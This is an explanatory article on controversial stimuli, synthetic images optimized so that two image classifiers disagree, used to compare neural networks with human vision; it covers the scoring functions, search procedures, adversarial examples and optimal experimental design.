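# Controversial stimuli: testing whether models and humans share an inductive bias

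## Why models that agree on ordinary images can still differ

A controversial stimulus is an input, usually a synthetic image, for which two or more models make clearly different predictions. Neuroscientists use such images to compare artificial neural networks as theories of human vision. They show an image to people and check which network, if any, predicted their response. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) introduced the method with networks that classify handwritten digits.

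Their simplest case involves two networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Call them model A and model B. Model A mislabels 0.29% of the collection's test images and model B 0.59%, and fifty real digits picked at random caused little or no disagreement between them. A computer search then altered an image of random noise, step by step, until model A classified it as a 7 and model B classified the same image as a 3. (A controversiality score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when each model confidently detects its own target digit and not the other's, guided the search.)

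People then report what they see in the finished image. If they see a 7, model B has failed to predict human recognition, and if they see a 3, model A has. Both models may also be wrong. In the Zuckerman Institute's 2026 interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes images that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 but that look like nothing to people. Across many images that divided the models, people agreed with some models more than with others, but the first question is how two networks that agree on nearly every real digit can contradict each other on this one.

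### Inductive bias

Two people asked to continue the series 1, 2, 4 might give different answers. One writes 8 because each number doubles the last, and the other writes 7 because the steps grow by one each time. Both rules fit the three given numbers and differ only from the fourth onward.

A classifier faces the same problem on a larger scale. It learns from a finite set of labelled images and must then label new ones. Many rules fit the training images equally well, and the one the classifier learns depends on its inductive bias, the explicit or implicit assumptions by which a learner generalizes from its training examples to new inputs. Designers build some of these assumptions into a network's architecture, and the training procedure introduces others that no one chose. People have an inductive bias too, and controversial stimuli test whether a given model shares it.

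In-distribution images come from the same source as the training data, as the MNIST test digits do for a network trained on the other MNIST digits. Out-of-distribution images come from a different source, as silhouettes do for a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that training minimizes error on in-distribution data, so it leaves a model's performance on any other distribution undetermined. Features that predicted the right label during training may become irrelevant or misleading on those other distributions.

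An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space, where each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. A classifier divides this space into regions, one per answer, and the border where the answer changes is its decision boundary. Real digits occupy a small part of the space. Two classifiers may have nearly the same boundaries near real digits but quite different ones elsewhere, because no training images constrained the boundaries there. The image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3 lies in one of the regions where their boundaries differ.

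### How high accuracy hides the difference

Agreement on ordinary images follows from accuracy by simple arithmetic. If two models give different labels to an image that has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. The share of test images on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

disagreement rate ≤ error rate of A + error rate of B

For the two digit classifiers, the limit is 0.29% + 0.59% = 0.88%, or fewer than nine images in a thousand. This limit holds however the networks work internally, so two models that both score well could rely on entirely different image features and still satisfy it.

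Comparing the models with people instead of with the official labels does little to distinguish them, because people also label ordinary digits almost perfectly. Golan and colleagues had people rate how likely each digit was to be present in an image, then correlated those ratings with each model's output. On ordinary test digits, the correlations for four networks with different designs, all trained only to map images to labels, were between 0.918 and 0.921.

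Digits are an easy task, but the problem also arises with harder ones. In a study of face perception, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) report that theoretically distinct networks often make indistinguishable predictions about randomly sampled faces. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the same problem in models that predict responses to natural stimuli such as speech. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an engineering version. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can behave very differently once in use, and the paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics, among other fields.

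Models' agreement in distribution can help predict their agreement out of distribution. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in some cases, the rate at which pairs of models agree out of distribution rises linearly with the rate at which they agree in distribution, across many kinds of shift. But these rates are measured over whole collections of images, so two models that usually agree can still contradict each other on particular images.

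### The pets and the cameras

Golan and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how ranking models by test accuracy can favor the one less like human vision. Suppose a network must separate pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph their pets with phones, professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, and each kind of camera leaves faint traces in the pixels. A network that relies on these traces can score very well on any test set collected in the same way, without having learned much about animals. A network that relies on the animal's shape instead might score lower while being closer to human vision.

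In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. Retrieval got worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and an encoder with a nearly perfect success rate could fall below 85%. This happened because the similarity between two encoded images depended partly on the cameras that took them.

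*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, comes closer to the pets example because it controls the training data. The researchers recompressed ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned a setting to each class of object and varied the proportion of images that received their class's setting, from none to all. As that proportion rose, accuracy increased on test images compressed in the same way but fell on the original test images. Anyone who tested only on the matching images would have concluded that the network was improving.

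Accuracy on the original images, however, did not drop noticeably until the artificial link between compression and class was fairly strong, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak. The experiments therefore show that networks will exploit invisible traces that are informative enough, but not that an ordinary photograph classifier relies mainly on information about the camera.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

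An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a model's answer differs from the correct one, which in practice usually means the human one. In the classic form, a change too small for people to notice flips the model's answer. Golan and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a special case of controversial stimuli, in which the disagreement is between a model and the truth. Searching for them is difficult because the correct answer must be known during the search. Attackers usually assume that a small change leaves the correct label the same, but this assumption fails for larger changes, which may alter what people see as well. Controversial stimuli don't require this assumption. When two models give contradictory answers, the image is an adversarial example for at least one of them, and human judgments collected afterwards determine which. Some adversarial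 examples are not controversial, however, because they mislead both models in the same way.

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial attacks. During training, an algorithm looks for small changes to each image, within a fixed bound, that raise the network's error, and the network learns to give the changed image its original label. A model trained in this way is called robust. For the four photograph classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), no colour value of any pixel could move by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. The best of the four correctly labelled 79.7% of unaltered test photographs and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks of that size. Reznik and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness fixes a model's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each natural image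 and does not directly determine where the borders between categories should run further out. A robust model can therefore have an inductive bias quite unlike the human one.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

The networks in these experiments also differ in what they learn about each class. A discriminative classifier learns only to map images to labels. In Kriegeskorte's illustration, it might recognize a 7 by one sharp angle, a diagonal line and a horizontal line. Those cues are enough to tell a 7 from the other nine digits, but may not be enough to tell it from a meaningless pattern that contains them, and nothing in the usual training set penalizes confusing the two.

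A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like. It estimates p(*x* | *y*), the probability of the image *x* given the class *y*, and favours the class under which the image is most probable. A discriminative classifier directly estimates p(*y* | *x*), the probability of the class given the image. One of the digit models that Golan and colleagues tested, Analysis by Synthesis, contains a separate generative network for each of the ten digits. A scribble that resembles no digit should ideally be improbable under all ten, but Golan and colleagues note that various deep generative models assign high probability to unfamiliar images whose simple statistics are close to the average of the training images.

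Both kinds of classifier can reach high accuracy on MNIST, and for the reasons above, their scores on ordinary digits are weak evidence of which one recognizes digits more like humans do.

### The noise ceiling

People differ in their responses, so no model can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the best agreement with human responses that any model could reach despite these differences. One has to know this ceiling before calling a model's agreement with people low.

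Suppose ten people are asked to label an image as 3 or 7, and eight choose 3. A model that gives a single answer agrees with 80% of them if it answers 3 and 20% if it answers 7, so no model can do better than 80% on this image. If people split this way on every image in an experiment, a model with an average agreement of 70% would be ten points below the maximum, rather than thirty.

Reznik and colleagues, who had exactly ten people judge each image, estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. For the upper bound, they predict each person's answer from the majority of all ten. This is slightly generous because the person's own answer counts toward the majority. For the lower bound, they use the majority of the other nine. If the ten split eight to two in favour of 3, both bounds are 80%, because the other nine always favour 3, which is right for eight people and wrong for two. If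 the ten split evenly, the majority of all ten is a tie, which scores one half, so the upper bound is 50%. But the other nine always lean five to four toward the answer the person didn't give, so the lower bound is 0%. Few images are ties, so the two bounds are fairly close when averaged over many images. A model that scores clearly below both bounds has missed something that people share.

Golan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to graded ratings. Their lower bound is the average correlation between each person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's.

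### Severe tests

A test of a model is severe if a model with the wrong inductive bias would probably fail it. Accuracy on held-out images from the training source is a mild test, which the network that sorts animals by camera would pass easily. Out-of-distribution images are a more severe test. Researchers have tried silhouettes, noise, filtered pictures and objects with the wrong surface texture, and networks that respond much as people do to ordinary photographs often respond differently from people to these images. The flexibility to fit any training set doesn't help a network here, because the training set does not contain the answer.

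Still, a noisy photograph may be hard for two models in the same way and so fail to distinguish them, because it was not designed to fall where their decision boundaries differ. With a controversial stimulus, the two models make incompatible predictions, so the human response must count against at least one of them. A model could match the human response to a single image by luck, so the evidence has to come from many images. Golan and colleagues used 720 in their digit experiment.

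## How to construct an image that two models classify differently

Constructing a controversial image requires a score for how strongly two models' classifications of an image conflict, and a search that changes the image to raise that score. Golan and colleagues' controversiality score compares two models and two classes at a time, such as models A and B and the digits 7 and 3. It is simpler than a Bayesian design, which would choose images by how much people's responses should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Golan and colleagues judged that design too difficult for complex networks without strong assumptions.

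### A score with two terms

Let A(7) be the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7, and let B(3) be the probability, according to model B, that it contains a 3. The simplest score is the smaller of these two numbers:

two-term score = min{A(7), B(3)}

The minimum of A(7) and B(3) is high only when both probabilities are high. An average would be less strict, because with A(7) = 1 and B(3) = 0 it would be 0.5 even though model B has not detected a 3. The minimum would be 0.

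The two-term score is enough if neither model can give a high probability to two classes at once. Whether a model can do so depends on the last step of its computation. A classifier first produces one number per class, called a logit, which may be positive or negative. A softmax output raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1. If a network with a softmax output gives 0.9 to 7, at most 0.1 remains for 3. A sigmoid output converts each logit separately:

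probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Each class then becomes its own yes-or-no question, and the ten probabilities may add up to more or less than 1.

Golan and colleagues gave all their models sigmoid outputs because people can see two digits in an image, or none. Softmax cannot express "none" because it only compares the logits with one another. Suppose a network's logit for 7 is −3 and its logit for every other digit is −10. Sigmoid gives the 7 a probability of about 0.05, which means the network has detected no digit, but softmax would give it a probability of 0.99.

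### Why the score needs four terms

With sigmoid outputs, the two-term score can be high for an image on which the models agree. If an image shows a 7 and a 3 drawn on top of each other, both models might give 0.9 to both digits. A(7) and B(3) are then both 0.9, and so is the score, even though the models agree completely. Golan and colleagues therefore add two terms that penalize each model for detecting the other model's digit:

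four-term score = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

For the overlapping digits, this is min{0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1} = 0.1.

On an image that does divide the models, model A might give 0.95 to 7 and 0.08 to 3, while model B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.15 to 7. The four terms are then 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85. The score is the lowest of these, 0.85, which comes from the 0.15 that model B gives to 7. Golan and colleagues counted an image as sufficiently controversial if it scored at least 0.75, which means that each model gives at least 0.75 to its own digit and at most 0.25 to the other's.

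The table sets these two cases beside two others, all with invented probabilities.

| Image | A(7) | A(3) | B(3) | B(7) | Two-term score | Four-term score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models detect both digits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both models detect only a 7 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model A detects a 7, model B detects nothing | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
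| Model A detects a 7, model B detects a 3 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The third row is also a disagreement, since people will either see a 7 in the image or not. Its score is still low, because a high score requires each model to detect a different digit. A search guided by this score will pass over images that only one model recognizes.

### Calibration

The score compares probabilities from different networks, so a probability of 0.9 should mean roughly the same in each. Many networks are too confident: their probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 even when their answers are often wrong. Golan and colleagues corrected for this by calibrating each model. They multiplied all its logits by one number and added another,

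calibrated logit = slope × logit + intercept,

with the same slope and intercept for all ten classes. For the digit models, they chose the two values that made the probabilities fit the labels of the MNIST test images as closely as possible. Because every class gets the same adjustment, the most probable class stays the same, and so does the model's accuracy.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and horses. The models differed widely in accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Golan and colleagues used a different calibration rule. Each calibrated model had to give a median probability of 0.9 to present categories and 0.1 to absent ones. These probabilities correspond to logits of about 2.2 and −2.2. If a model's median logits were 12 for present categories and −8 for absent ones, a slope of 0.22 and an intercept of −0.44 would change them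 to 2.2 and −2.2.

Both rules use ordinary images, so they put the models on a common scale for digits and photographs like those in the training data. They can't guarantee that a probability of 0.9 for a synthetic image means the same thing in two models.

### The smooth minimum

A program can raise the score by gradient ascent. The gradient gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. The program changes all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, then repeats the process on the new image.

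The four-term score is hard to maximize this way. Only its smallest term affects the result, so a step may improve that term while worsening the other three. The sigmoid also flattens near 0 and 1, which makes the gradient there close to zero. If model A gives a noise image a probability of 0.00001 of being a 7, even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

Golan and colleagues therefore had the program climb a related quantity, which uses logits in place of probabilities and a smooth minimum in place of the strict one. Let *a*(7) be model A's calibrated logit for 7, and so on. Reversing the sign of a logit turns its probability *p* into 1 − *p*, so the four terms become *a*(7), −*a*(3), *b*(3) and −*b*(7). The smooth minimum combines them as

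−log( e^(−α·*a*(7)) + e^(α·*a*(3)) + e^(−α·*b*(3)) + e^(α·*b*(7)) )

The smallest term contributes the largest exponential and so has the most influence, and α controls how much the others count. In the example with a score of 0.85, the four terms expressed as logits are about 2.94, 2.44, 2.20 and 1.73. With α = 1, the weakest term has 41% of the influence on the gradient and the strongest has 12%. With α = 10, the weakest has 99%. Golan and colleagues ran each search with α = 1, then 10, then 100, so early steps improved all four terms together and later steps almost entirely improved whichever term was smallest.

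### From noise to a controversial digit

For the digit models, each search went as follows.

1. The program creates an image of 28 × 28 pixels and gives each pixel a random brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white).
2. It estimates the gradient by trial. For each pixel, it computes the smooth minimum once with the pixel brighter by an amount *h* and once with the pixel darker by *h*, then divides the difference by 2*h*. With 784 pixels, this means evaluating 1,568 altered copies of the image.
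3. It tries nine step sizes in the direction of the gradient. The longest is the largest step that keeps every pixel between black and white, and the others are a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/256 of it. The program keeps the most effective one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the image stops improving. It then halves *h* and continues, from *h* = 1 down to *h* = 1/256.
5. It raises α, sets *h* back to 1 and goes through the procedure again from the current image.
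6. At the end it computes the four-term score. If the score is below 0.85, it starts again from new noise, up to a limit of five attempts.

The image described earlier, which one model classifies as a 7 and the other as a 3, took 373 steps.

Estimating gradients by trial is slow, and for most networks a program can calculate the exact gradient. It can't do so for Analysis by Synthesis, the model with a separate generative network for each digit, because that model runs its own search to classify each image. Golan and colleagues therefore used the trial method for every digit model. When *h* is 1, the program compares a fully white pixel with a fully black one, so the estimate reflects broad trends in the score rather than small bumps. Even for networks with exact gradients, these searches ended less often at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves but whose score is still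 low.

All the CIFAR-10 models had exact gradients, and searches that used them rarely ended at poor local maxima. Each image had 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The program adjusted unrestricted numbers and passed them through a sigmoid to keep the colour values within the permitted range. It stopped when the last 50 steps had raised the best score by less than 0.1%. Most searches succeeded at the first attempt.

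An image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3 differs from one with the labels swapped, so ten digits give 90 ordered pairs. Each of the 36 pairs of digit models required 90 searches, or 3,240 in all. For each pair of models, Golan and colleagues then selected the set of 20 images with the highest total score in which every digit was each model's target exactly twice.

### Why the search starts from noise

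Golan and colleagues also started the program from real digits, using 3s, 7s and 8s from the test set. When both models were ordinary discriminative classifiers, the finished image still looked like the starting digit. Small changes alter these models' answers so easily that the search found a controversial image close to any starting point. A person who sees an 8 in such an image is responding to the experimenter's choice of starting image, and neither model predicted an 8.

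If the search starts from noise, any digit that people recognize in the result came from optimizing the models' outputs. Starting from noise also guards against gradient obfuscation, where a model can appear robust only because its gradients give attacks little useful direction. A search that starts from a real 7 could hide this problem, since the model already detects the 7. A search from noise has to bring the model from no detection to a confident one, so if the gradients are uninformative, it clearly fails.

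### Searching the inputs of an image generator

A search over pixels can produce any image, and many of the results look like nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues note that this often happened in the 2020 study when both models were robust. They consider a meaningless pattern a less direct test of where a model separates one kind of object from another, although a model that confidently classifies such a pattern clearly differs from people.

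Their 2026 method therefore searches among the images that BigGAN, a neural network already trained on ImageNet, can produce. BigGAN generates a picture from 128 random numbers, which determine details of the picture, and 1,000 numbers that specify how much of each ImageNet class it should contain. Reznik and colleagues left BigGAN unchanged and searched only for inputs.

Suppose we want an image that model A classifies as a lion and model B classifies as a race car. The search varies 130 numbers. The first 128 are BigGAN's random numbers, and the other two are scores for lion and race car. The program divides these scores by 3 and applies a softmax to get two proportions that add up to 1. Equal scores give an even mixture, and scores of 3 and 0 give about 73% lion and 27% race car. The other 998 classes stay at zero.

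The search minimizes

loss = −log A(lion) − log B(race car)

where both probabilities come from softmax outputs over all 1,000 classes. The loss approaches zero only when both probabilities approach 1. If both are 0.9, it is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a probability near zero.

An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), searches for the 130 numbers with the lowest loss. It starts with a probability distribution over possible inputs, centred on 128 random numbers and equal scores for the two classes. In each generation, it draws 22 candidates from the distribution. BigGAN turns each candidate into an image, both classifiers evaluate the image, and the program computes the loss. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and adjusts how widely, and in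 which directions, the next candidates will vary. The search ends when a built-in stopping rule applies or after 500 generations (11,000 images). BigGAN then generates the finished image from the input at the centre of the final distribution.

This procedure uses only the classifiers' output probabilities, so gradient obfuscation can't affect it. It would also work with a classifier available only as an online service, if the service returns probabilities or logits. Reznik and colleagues add that evaluating many candidates in each generation makes the search less sensitive to its starting point.

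They applied it to four robust classifiers, which form six pairs. Using all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have given 999,000 ordered pairs of classes for each pair of models, so they chose eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, and they did eight runs for each combination of model pair and class pair, or 2,688 runs in total.

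Reznik and colleagues used the two-term score to choose among the finished images. An image qualified only if each model gave a higher probability to its own target class than to the other model's. This condition replaces the two extra terms that Golan and colleagues needed. With softmax outputs, a score above 0.5 guarantees that the condition holds, because less than 0.5 remains for the other class. An image with a lower score can fail it. For example, model A might give 0.4 to its target, lion, and 0.45 to race car.

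Ranking by the two-term score also corrects a weakness of the loss, which depends only on the product of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same loss as 0.6 and 0.6. The score is 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the image on which both models are reasonably confident ranks higher. Reznik and colleagues kept the three highest-scoring images for each combination, 1,008 in total.

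### What the generator rules out

The search controls only 130 numbers, while each BigGAN picture has 49,152 values (128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each). It can't adjust pixels one by one, so it can't produce the static-like patterns that a pixel search often ends with. Reznik and colleagues also limited the length of the 128 random numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. A typical random draw has a length of about 11.3, and the program shrank the numbers whenever their length exceeded 11.5. This kept BigGAN's inputs close to those it had received in training.

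The program then enlarged each picture before passing it to the classifiers, so they received little detail finer than BigGAN's own pixels. Only two classes could contribute to each picture, so every image was some mixture of the two disputed objects.

All the resulting images contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous or hard to describe. Such images suit a test of where models and people place the boundary between two kinds of object. But searching only BigGAN's images leaves out most of the image space, including every disagreement that depends on fine texture or on shapes BigGAN never learned to generate. BigGAN and the four classifiers learned from the same collection of photographs, so even BigGAN's odd images are probably closer to the training data than images found by a pixel search.

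### Maximum differentiation competition

Before these experiments, Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed optimizing stimuli to tell apart two models that predict a single perceptual quantity, such as the contrast or quality of an image. They argued that no fixed set of test images could cover the space of possible images, because even one sample from each of its most basic subdivisions would require 2^N images, where N is the number of pixels.

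In their method, a program holds one model's output constant while it searches for two stimuli, one that makes the other model's output as high as possible and one that makes it as low as possible. People then compare the two stimuli. If they easily see a difference in the quantity being modelled, the model whose output stayed constant is wrong. The program repeats the procedure with the models' roles reversed.

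Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. Model 1 defines perceived contrast as the difference in luminance between the square and the background, and model 2 divides that difference by the background's luminance. Suppose luminance can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40. Model 1 then gives a contrast of 20, and model 2 gives a contrast of 1.

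Model 1 stays at 20 as long as the square is 20 brighter than the background. The extreme stimuli are then a background of 10 with a square of 30, for which model 2 gives 2, and a background of 80 with a square of 100, for which it gives 0.25. Model 2 stays at 1 as long as the square is twice as bright as the background. The extremes are then a background of 10 with a square of 20, for which model 1 gives 10, and a background of 50 with a square of 100, for which it gives 50. If people see a clear difference in contrast between the first two stimuli and hardly any between the second two, model 2 is the better model.

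For photographs, the search has to follow gradients. At each step, the program takes the direction that most increases the second model's output and removes the part of it that would change the first model's output. It then makes a small correction to return the first model's output exactly to its original value.

Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare two measures of how much a distorted image differs from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The structural similarity index compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches in the two images. Five people judged 200 pairs of synthesized images, made from ten photographs at ten levels of initial noise. At low noise levels, they couldn't tell the images in a pair apart. At medium and high levels, they distinguished images with equal mean squared error much more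 easily than images with equal structural similarity, which favoured structural similarity as a model of perceived quality. However, structural similarity still had a problem at high noise levels, because the observers disagreed strongly about which image was better in pairs it rated as equal.

Controversial stimuli extend this approach to classification. plenoptic's software guide, *MAD Competition Usage*, describes the original competition as between metrics that take two images and return one number. A classifier returns a number for every class. Golan and colleagues point out that maximum differentiation alters a source image locally, whereas their search can go anywhere in image space. The human task also differs. In maximum differentiation, people compare two images, and only a difference they notice counts against the model whose output was held constant. With a controversial stimulus,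 people report what they see in one image, and no answer can agree with both models.

### The formal relation to adversarial examples

The four-term score also covers adversarial examples, if the truth takes the place of model B. Let T(3) be 1 when the image really shows a 3 and 0 when it does not, and define T(7) in the same way. The score becomes

min{A(7), 1 − A(3), T(3), 1 − T(7)}

For an image that shows a 3 and no 7, the last two terms are 1, and the score is high when model A detects a 7 and no 3. The score is 0 for any image that does not show a 3. Maximizing this score would produce ideal adversarial examples, but the program would need the true label of every image it tried. The search for the image that one model classifies as a 7 and the other as a 3 took 373 steps, with 1,568 altered copies at each step, so people would have had to label more than half a million images.

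The attackers' usual assumption, that a small change leaves the label the same, serves as a stand-in for the truth. With a limit ε on the change to an image *x*₀ that shows a 3, the problem is to

maximize A(7) for *x*, subject to distance(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ ε

which a computer can solve without consulting anyone. But the assumption can be false even inside the permitted distance. Golan and colleagues cite "invariance attacks", in which a person edits an image by hand so that it shows a different class while staying within ε of the original. A model that keeps its answer counts as robust by this definition and is nevertheless wrong.

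The program searching for a controversial stimulus can evaluate model B as often as necessary. People judge only the finished image, so an expensive standard of truth, such as ratings from 30 people, is practical. However, the experimenter can't choose in advance which model will be wrong.

### When the search fails

Some searches end without a sufficiently controversial image. In the grids of digits that Golan and colleagues published, a few cells are empty because no attempt reached a score of 0.75. One possible reason is that no such image exists. If two models assigned exactly the same regions of image space to 7 and to 3, no search could find an image that one classified as a 7 and the other as a 3. This could happen even if the models disagreed about other digits.

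A search may also miss an image that exists, because it stopped at a local maximum, followed an uninformative gradient or used up its attempts. Reznik and colleagues ran eight searches for each combination of models and classes, 2,688 in all, and needed three qualifying images from each combination. Some combinations produced fewer than three, which left them with 991 of the 1,008 images. Further runs from new starting points found the other 17. A search confined to a generator may also miss suitable images outside the generator's range.

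Wang and Simoncelli noted the same asymmetry in their own method. If people can't tell two optimized images apart, the result may mean nothing, because the search may have missed a more extreme pair. But if people can tell them apart, the model that rated the images as equal is wrong, even if a more extreme pair exists. Likewise, a controversial image that scores 0.85 shows that two models disagree, even if the search missed a more controversial one.

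The individual terms of a low score can help narrow down the cause. If all four probabilities are near 0.9, the search made both models detect both digits but failed to separate them. If A(7) is still near 0, model A never detected a 7. This might be because every change that raised A(7) lowered B(3), or because the search could not get model A to detect a 7 at all. Running the search again with model A alone would distinguish these explanations.

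## Choosing stimuli that separate several models

The pairwise controversiality score compares two models at a time. An image that separates models A and B may not distinguish C from D, so an experimenter with six candidate models needs a set of stimuli and a way to evaluate the set before collecting responses. Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem, called optimal experimental design, since at least the 1960s.

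### What one answer is worth

The tutorial *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* presents the Bayesian form of the problem as a search. The researcher lists what can vary in the experiment, such as which stimuli to present, and picks a utility function that measures how well a design serves the experiment's purpose. A program then looks for the design with the highest utility. If the purpose is to find out which model is right, a typical utility is the expected information gain, which is how much a response would reduce uncertainty about the models, averaged over the responses people might give.

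Uncertainty between two models can be measured in bits. If one model is right with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 1 bit when the models are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certainly right.

Suppose models A and B are equally likely, and we ask a person whether an image contains a 7. Model A predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, and model B with probability 0.1. If the person answers yes, the probability that model A is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the person answers no, it falls to 0.1. Either way, our uncertainty about which model is right drops from 1 bit to H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits, so one answer provides about 0.53 bits of information.

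For a second image, the models give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. A "yes" raises the probability of model A only from 0.5 to 0.505. A "no" lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, but should come only once in fifty answers. On average, one answer provides about 0.004 bits, less than a hundredth as much as an answer about the first image. Answers about ordinary test digits are similarly uninformative.

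An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. If both models give a "yes" a probability of 0.5, nobody can predict the answer, yet it is worth nothing, because both models expected it equally. An equivalent formula makes this clear:

expected information gain = H(average of the models' predictions) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if we knew which model was right. The difference comes from disagreement between the models.

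The formula also works for more than two models, with each model weighted by its probability. If three equally likely models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to a "yes", the initial uncertainty is 1.58 bits and one answer provides about 0.48 bits. More answers about the same image can never separate the second model from the third, because both make the same prediction. With six equally likely models, the initial uncertainty is 2.58 bits, and a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit. A good set therefore needs stimuli that divide the models in different ways.

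### Origins in the statistics of model discrimination

The oldest version of the idea is to observe where the models' predictions differ most. According to *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 that a researcher fit two rival models to the existing observations, then make the next observation where the squared difference between the fitted models' predictions is largest. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025), which deals with differential equations in biology, still describes design for model discrimination as maximizing the discrepancy between competing models' predictions.

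Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, considered cases where theory suggests several possible mechanisms for a phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. They too proposed a sequential procedure, but with a different criterion. *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation* explains that it used Shannon information, the quantity measured in bits above. Information accounts for noise as well as the size of the disagreement. A difference of 2 units between two predictions helps a lot in telling the models apart if measurements vary by 1 unit, but very little if they vary by 10.

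Another difficulty is that a model with adjustable parameters may be able to fit whatever the experiment finds. The standard treatment is T-optimality, which Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012) trace to a 1975 paper by Atkinson and Fedorov in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*. The experimenter assumes that one model is correct and chooses the design that makes the rival's best fit as poor as possible.

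Suppose the correct model is the curve *y* = *x*² for *x* between −1 and 1, and the rival is a straight line of any height and slope. If we measure only at −1 and 1, the flat line *y* = 1 fits perfectly, so the experiment can't distinguish the two models. If we divide the measurements equally among −1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3, with a mean squared error of 0.22. The T-optimal design puts half the measurements at 0 and a quarter at each end. The best line is then flat at 1/2 and misses every point by 1/2, so its mean squared error is 0.25, the highest any design can guarantee.

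In *Optimizing Experimental Design for Comparing Models of Brain Function*, Daunizeau, Preuschoff and colleagues (2011) applied formal design to comparing models of brain networks. They rated designs by how accurately the analysis would select the right model. In the example with two digit models, an experimenter who picks the model favoured by a single answer will be wrong 10% of the time with the first image and 49% with the second, which is close to chance.

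Researchers have since automated the choice of stimuli. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to run psychology experiments. When an agent designs the experiment, it proposes candidate stimuli, a program uses the rival models' predictions to compute each candidate's expected information gain, and the system keeps about 32.

### How controversial stimuli fit in

Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte published the review *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute* in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in August 2026. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's summary, *New Publication* (2026), the review treats designing new stimuli and selecting existing ones as two ways to make models' predictions diverge, and explicitly connects both to Bayesian optimal experimental design.

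In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Kriegeskorte called expected information gain the ideal objective but said that heuristic approximations may be preferable in practice. The pairwise controversiality score is one such approximation, and it can rank images differently from expected information gain. Two images in the earlier table scored 0.85 and 0.05. If people answered "yes" to a 7 with the probabilities that the models gave, the expected information gain would be about 0.54 bits for the first image and about 0.79 bits for the second, in which model B detected no digit.

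However, the calculation in bits depends on the strong assumption that a network's outputs predict how often people will see each digit. An output of 0.95 for a 7 is the network's confidence that the image contains a 7, not a prediction that 5% of people will fail to see one. The controversiality score requires only that high outputs mean a model has detected a digit and low outputs mean it has not.

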